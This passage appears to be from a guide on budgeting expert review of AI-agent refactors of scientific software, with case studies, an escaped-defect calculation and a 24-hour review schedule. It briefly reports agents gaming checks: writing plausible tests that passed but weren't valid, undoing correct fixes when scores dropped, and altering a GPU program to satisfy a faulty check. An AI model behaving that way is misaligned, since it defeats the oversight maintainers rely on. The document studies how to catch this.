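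| CLAX-PT | Tuned number, 0.27, in a formula | Physicist who asked for its source |

The compiler required the least expert time of these checks. GAMESS had passed single numbers to array arguments for decades because its usual compiler setting allowed it. According to *An Agentic Workflow for Legacy HPC Modernization*, the strict Fortran 2008 setting rejected those calls before any test ran. The work left to people did not grow with the number of converted lines.

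The table can't show how common each kind of defect is, because it includes only defects that somebody found.

### What makes a change need more review

| Factor | Less expert time | More expert time |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the reference output | The old program gives identical output on every run | Nobody has trusted results to compare with |
| Reach of the change | One routine, with the same arguments as before | An array that hundreds of routines read |
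| Effect on results | Results must stay the same | Results should change |
| Cost of a silent error | A progress message is wrong | A published forecast is wrong |
| Ease of reversal | A switch restores the old routine | Users already have files in a new format |

These factors can't be added into a score, because one can outweigh the rest. Suppose someone replaces the 0.1 in the toy model's `heat` routine with a newly measured value. The change affects one line and is easy to undo. But the results should change, so the old output can't be used to check the new value. Every later forecast will depend on that value, so an expert should check where it came from.

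Moving the temperature array out of the model's global state affects hundreds of files but must not change the results. Comparing results from before and after the move can check most of the arithmetic, so the expert can review which code owns the array, the order in which routines run, and options the tests don't cover.

### Eight projects from maintenance to redesign

*Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues) collects eight accounts of using agents on scientific software projects, mostly in genomics. OpenAI, which makes Codex, published this field report in July 2026, and its employees wrote or co-wrote three of the accounts. The contributors described their work after finishing it, and the coordinators did not rerun every benchmark. The projects are a selected group, and most estimates of human effort are impressions.

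OpenAI's *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (2026), a web summary with the same title, also appears to contain an error. It says that five projects used Codex alone and three used it with Claude Code, but the account of rustar-aligner, one of the largest rewrites, says that its team used Claude Code throughout and doesn't mention Codex.

Li and colleagues report that validation took people more work when a change affected more of the program or altered its scientific behaviour. Six of the projects show the range:

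| Project | Change | Reference | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| HI.SIM, which simulates DNA sequencing | Local speed improvements | Byte-identical output | Wrote the initial prompt and did little else |
| MHCflurry, which predicts targets for immune cells | Nearly 10,000 changed lines, to replace a machine-learning library | Predictions of the released models, within small tolerances | Set the limits and repeatedly questioned the agents |
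| RustQC, which checks the quality of RNA data | Fifteen tools merged into one program | Output of the original tools | Built the tests and steered the agent for more than a month |
| rustar-aligner, which matches RNA sequences to a genome | Rewrite of more than 20,000 lines | STAR, the original program | Chose the design and the testing method |
| bayesm, which fits statistical models | Rewrite, followed by new methods | The original package, with gaps for the new methods | Spent under five hours guiding the rewrite, then corrected the new methods |
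| HelixForge, which inserts mutations into genome data | Redesign for GPUs | No exact reference | Set the order of work and judged whether the output looked realistic |

HI.SIM needed so little attention because its changes were local and its output had to stay byte-for-byte identical. The agent also built the benchmarks and regression checks itself, which would be a risk in a project with a weaker reference.

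On 10,000 yeast sequences, rustar-aligner, the rewrite of STAR, agreed with the original more than 99.8% of the time, after allowing for ties that either program may break at random. The team then ran it inside a complete RNA analysis workflow and found errors that affected other programs. One added 33 to a quality field and doubled the reported average. Another dropped data that a later program needed to estimate how active each gene was. Comparing the aligner's main output fields had not revealed either error.

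The agents also got stuck at about 90% agreement. Several errors overlapped, so correcting one made the test results worse, and the agents undid the correction. The team told them to continue despite temporary setbacks and to trace single sequences through both programs.

In the bayesm project, the original rewrite met its accuracy limits, but both extensions, which were supposed to change the results, were wrong at first. One added a sampling method that requires a measure of how widely each parameter can vary, and the agent's code returned the reciprocal of that value. The parameters in the first test model had similar ranges, so another adjustment compensated for the mistake and the averages agreed with the old method's. The team found the cause after a second model failed to converge.

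Simulation-based calibration revealed another error in the same extension. This test repeatedly draws a true parameter value, simulates data from it and runs the sampler on those data. If the sampler is correct, the true value is equally likely to fall at any rank among the sampler's draws. The faulty code produced a lopsided distribution of ranks. Finding the error required a statistician who knew that this test existed and that comparing averages wasn't enough.

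Good tests did not always replace reading the code line by line. Ewels, who led RustQC, skipped that reading because he compared the program's output with that of the original tools on real data from several organisms. RustQC's users could also return to the old tools with roughly a one-line change to their settings. Ferguson, too, had an outside reference when he built svb, a library that compresses data from DNA sequencers. He still read the code at every iteration, because the agent kept simplifying the method incorrectly and writing plausible tests that passed but weren't valid.

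### Predicting review effort from a pull request's structure

A maintainer with a long queue of pull requests might want to know which ones will take the most time to review. In *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict this from information available when an agent opens the request. They used 33,707 agent-written pull requests from 2,807 projects. The model's inputs include the number of added lines, the number and types of files, and the length of the description. A request counts as high-effort if its combined number of reviews and comments is in the top 20%.

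They measured the model's accuracy by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random high-effort request above a random lower-effort one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The model scored 0.96 on requests later than those in its training data, and 0.83 on projects absent from that data. Reviewing the top fifth of its ranking would cover 69% of the high-effort requests. Size alone scored 0.93 on later requests but only 0.65 on new projects, so the other features matter most for new projects.

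But the model predicts how much people will discuss a change, not whether the change is right. Agents' pull requests were merged within a minute 28.3% of the time, and a wrong one that nobody commented on would still count as low-effort. Dao and colleagues found that the model missed small, safe-looking requests that stalled because the agent couldn't handle subjective feedback. They also leave subtle logic bugs to future work. The packed-index error in GAMESS came from a single declaration, and the size and file type of such a change wouldn't mark it as dangerous.

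The prediction is even less useful for an invasive refactor, which will rank near the top simply because it changes so many files. Dao and colleagues acknowledge that a filter based on size could penalise necessary refactors. A maintainer can use the ranking to reserve time for review, but should decide what to read from the factors above.

### Counting the errors that escape

Suppose an agent refactors 6,000 lines of the toy weather model and introduces 40 defects. Thirty are local, such as a wrong index inside one routine. Seven lie between components, such as two calls in the wrong order or a variable missing from the restart file. Three concern scientific meaning, such as a formula that fits the test cases but represents the wrong process.

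At 300 lines an hour, an expert could read every changed line in 20 hours. The same 20 hours could go to structure and science instead, meaning the declarations, the main loop, the data exchanges, the new constants and the physical behaviour of the results. The percentages below are invented rates, chosen to show how the calculation works:

| Kind of defect | Number | Automated checks catch | Line reading catches | Structure and science review catches |
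|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 30 | 95% | 60% | 10% |
| Between components | 7 | 60% | 30% | 70% |
| Scientific meaning | 3 | 10% | 10% | 60% |

A defect escapes only if every check misses it. For each kind of defect, the expected number of escapes is the number of defects times the miss rate of each check. The total is the sum over all kinds:

E = Σ (number of defects × miss rate of check 1 × miss rate of check 2 × …)

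For defects between components, the automated checks miss 40% and the structure and science review misses 30%. That leaves 7 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.84 defects. The full results are:

| Kind of defect | Automated checks only | With line reading | With structure and science review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 1.50 | 0.60 | 1.35 |
| Between components | 2.80 | 1.96 | 0.84 |
| Scientific meaning | 2.70 | 2.43 | 1.08 |
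| Total | 7.0 | 5.0 | 3.3 |

Line reading removes two more defects, while the structure and science review removes almost four in the same number of hours. Line reading removes fewer because it is best at finding local errors, and the tests have already caught nearly all of those.

Now suppose the automated checks are weak and, again using invented rates, catch only 50% of local defects, 30% of those between components and none of those in scientific meaning. The checks alone leave 22.9 defects. Adding line reading now leaves fewer defects (12.1) than adding the structure and science review (16.2, of which 13.5 are local), which reverses the earlier result.

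With the other rates from the first example unchanged, the two kinds of reading leave the same number of errors when the automated checks catch about 84% of local defects. Below that, line reading leaves fewer. The exact threshold depends on invented rates, but a maintainer needs to find out what share of local defects the checks catch before skipping the full reading.

Strengthening the checks can be better than either kind of reading. With strong checks and no reading, 7.0 defects remain, compared with 12.1 with weak checks and 20 hours of reading. If the expert can fix the tests in those 20 hours, they should do that first.

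#### What the multiplication assumes

Multiplying the miss rates assumes that the checks miss defects independently, meaning that for each kind of defect, a reader is as likely to notice an error the tests missed as one they caught. The misses probably overlap, as with two AI reviewers.

The opposite extreme is complete overlap, where the check with the lower catch rate finds nothing that the other doesn't. Only the lower of the two miss rates then counts for each kind of defect:

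| Automated checks | Second check | Escapes if independent | Escapes with complete overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Line reading | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| Strong | Structure and science | 3.3 | 4.8 |
| Weak | Line reading | 12.1 | 19.6 |
| Weak | Structure and science | 16.2 | 18.3 |

With strong checks, the structure and science review is better in both cases. With weak checks, line reading loses its advantage if the overlap is complete. If the tests are weak because they never run much of the code, complete overlap is unlikely, since a reader can still see errors in that code. It's more likely if the tests and the reader rely on the same mistaken description.

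The calculation also counts every defect equally. If an error in scientific meaning does as much harm as five other errors, the weighted total when the automated checks are weak is 21.0 with the structure and science review and 22.9 with line reading. But a program with more than 13 local errors still isn't ready to merge, so a maintainer should relax line reading only after showing that the automated checks are strong.

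#### How to show that the checks are strong

The maintainer can estimate the first column of catch rates by planting errors, but a handful is too few. If the tests catch 19 of 20 planted local errors, the observed rate is 95%, but the true rate could plausibly be as low as 78%, which is below the 84% threshold. If they catch 57 of 60, the observed rate is also 95%, but the lower limit is about 87%. Both limits are one-sided, at 95% confidence.

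Errors between components, such as swapped calls and missing restart variables, need a separate set. Errors of scientific meaning are the hardest to imitate, because an expert has to think of a wrong theory that still fits the data. The catch rate for these errors will remain a guess, which is another reason to reserve expert time for them.

### A 24-hour schedule

The schedule below covers the 20 hours of review plus four hours for preparing and testing the checks. All 24 hours are the expert's own, spread over about two and a half weeks in two one-hour sittings a day. Agents and scripts do the conversions, test runs and searches between sittings.

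| Hour | Work | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the options users need, the deliberate oddities and the forbidden changes | What the agent may change |
| 2 | Choose the test runs, the quantities to compare and the limits | Which differences matter |
| 3 | Read the comparison script and the list of output it ignores | Whether a pass can be trusted |
| 4 | Examine the planted errors that the tests missed | Whether to relax line reading |
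| 5–6 | Read the first three converted routines in full | Whether the agent should continue |
| 7–12 | Check argument lists, data ownership, the main loop, data exchanges and restart files | Whether the parts fit together |
| 13–18 | Trace new constants, check changed formulas, and examine budgets and special cases | Whether the science is right |
| 19–21 | Read up to 900 lines that no test runs or that work in parallel | Whether the untested code is acceptable |
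| 22 | Read 300 lines chosen at random from the whole change | Whether local errors are still common |
| 23 | Investigate differences that the comparison left unexplained | Whether each one is harmless |
| 24 | Question the owner and check the description of the change | Whether to merge |

The first two hours come before the agent writes any code. The agent can then build the test scripts and plant the errors, except for a few that the expert contributes. In hour 3, the expert looks for checks that pass wrong code and checks that fail correct code. In HelixForge, a faulty check reported an imbalance in the data, and the agents changed the GPU program to satisfy it.

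If the tests fall short in hour 4, the expert should strengthen them before reviewing the rest. If that isn't possible, the expert spends the next 20 hours reading every changed line and needs extra time for the structure and science review. The maintainer can also reduce the scope of the refactor until there is enough time for both.

The six hours on science may be more than this refactor needs. If every result is identical and the tests run all the changed code, the expert can finish this part quickly and spend the remaining hours on code the tests don't reach. If the refactor also introduces a new cloud formula, six hours may be too few, which is another reason to keep such changes out of the refactor.

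In hour 22, the expert reads a random twentieth of the change to test the decision to skip the other lines. With strong checks, 1.5 local errors remain on average, and an expert who notices 60% of the errors in the lines they read has about a 4.5% chance of finding one. With weak checks, 15 remain and the chance is about 37%. Finding an error is therefore about eight times as likely if the checks are weak. Finding none is less informative, because that would still happen about 63% of the time with weak checks.

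### Signs that full reading is needed again

A maintainer who has relaxed line reading should return to it when any of these happens:

- **The random sample contains a local error that the tests ran but did not detect.** The expert should read the rest of that file and find out why the tests passed.
- **The planted errors no longer represent the work.** A catch rate measured on a serial program doesn't apply once the agent starts adding parallel loops.
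- **Someone has changed an expected value, a tolerance or the list of ignored output without a scientific reason.** Every change accepted since then needs another look.
- **The results were supposed to stay identical, but the team now accepts small differences.** The reference has become weaker, and a tuned number can hide within the new limit.
- **The agent repeats a mistake after a correction.** A search may find the other instances, but if the mistake takes a different form each time, someone has to read all the affected routines.
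- **A user finds an error in code that passed every check.** The maintainer should add a test for it, then look for similar errors in the code that nobody read.

The expert can limit the full reading to the code that relied on the failed check. If the restart test never compared soil moisture, the expert has to read the restart routines and everything that sets soil moisture, but can skip the radiation code. If the comparison script itself was faulty, its passes no longer count for any file, and the maintainer has to repair the script and rerun the tests before deciding how much of the 6,000 lines to read.
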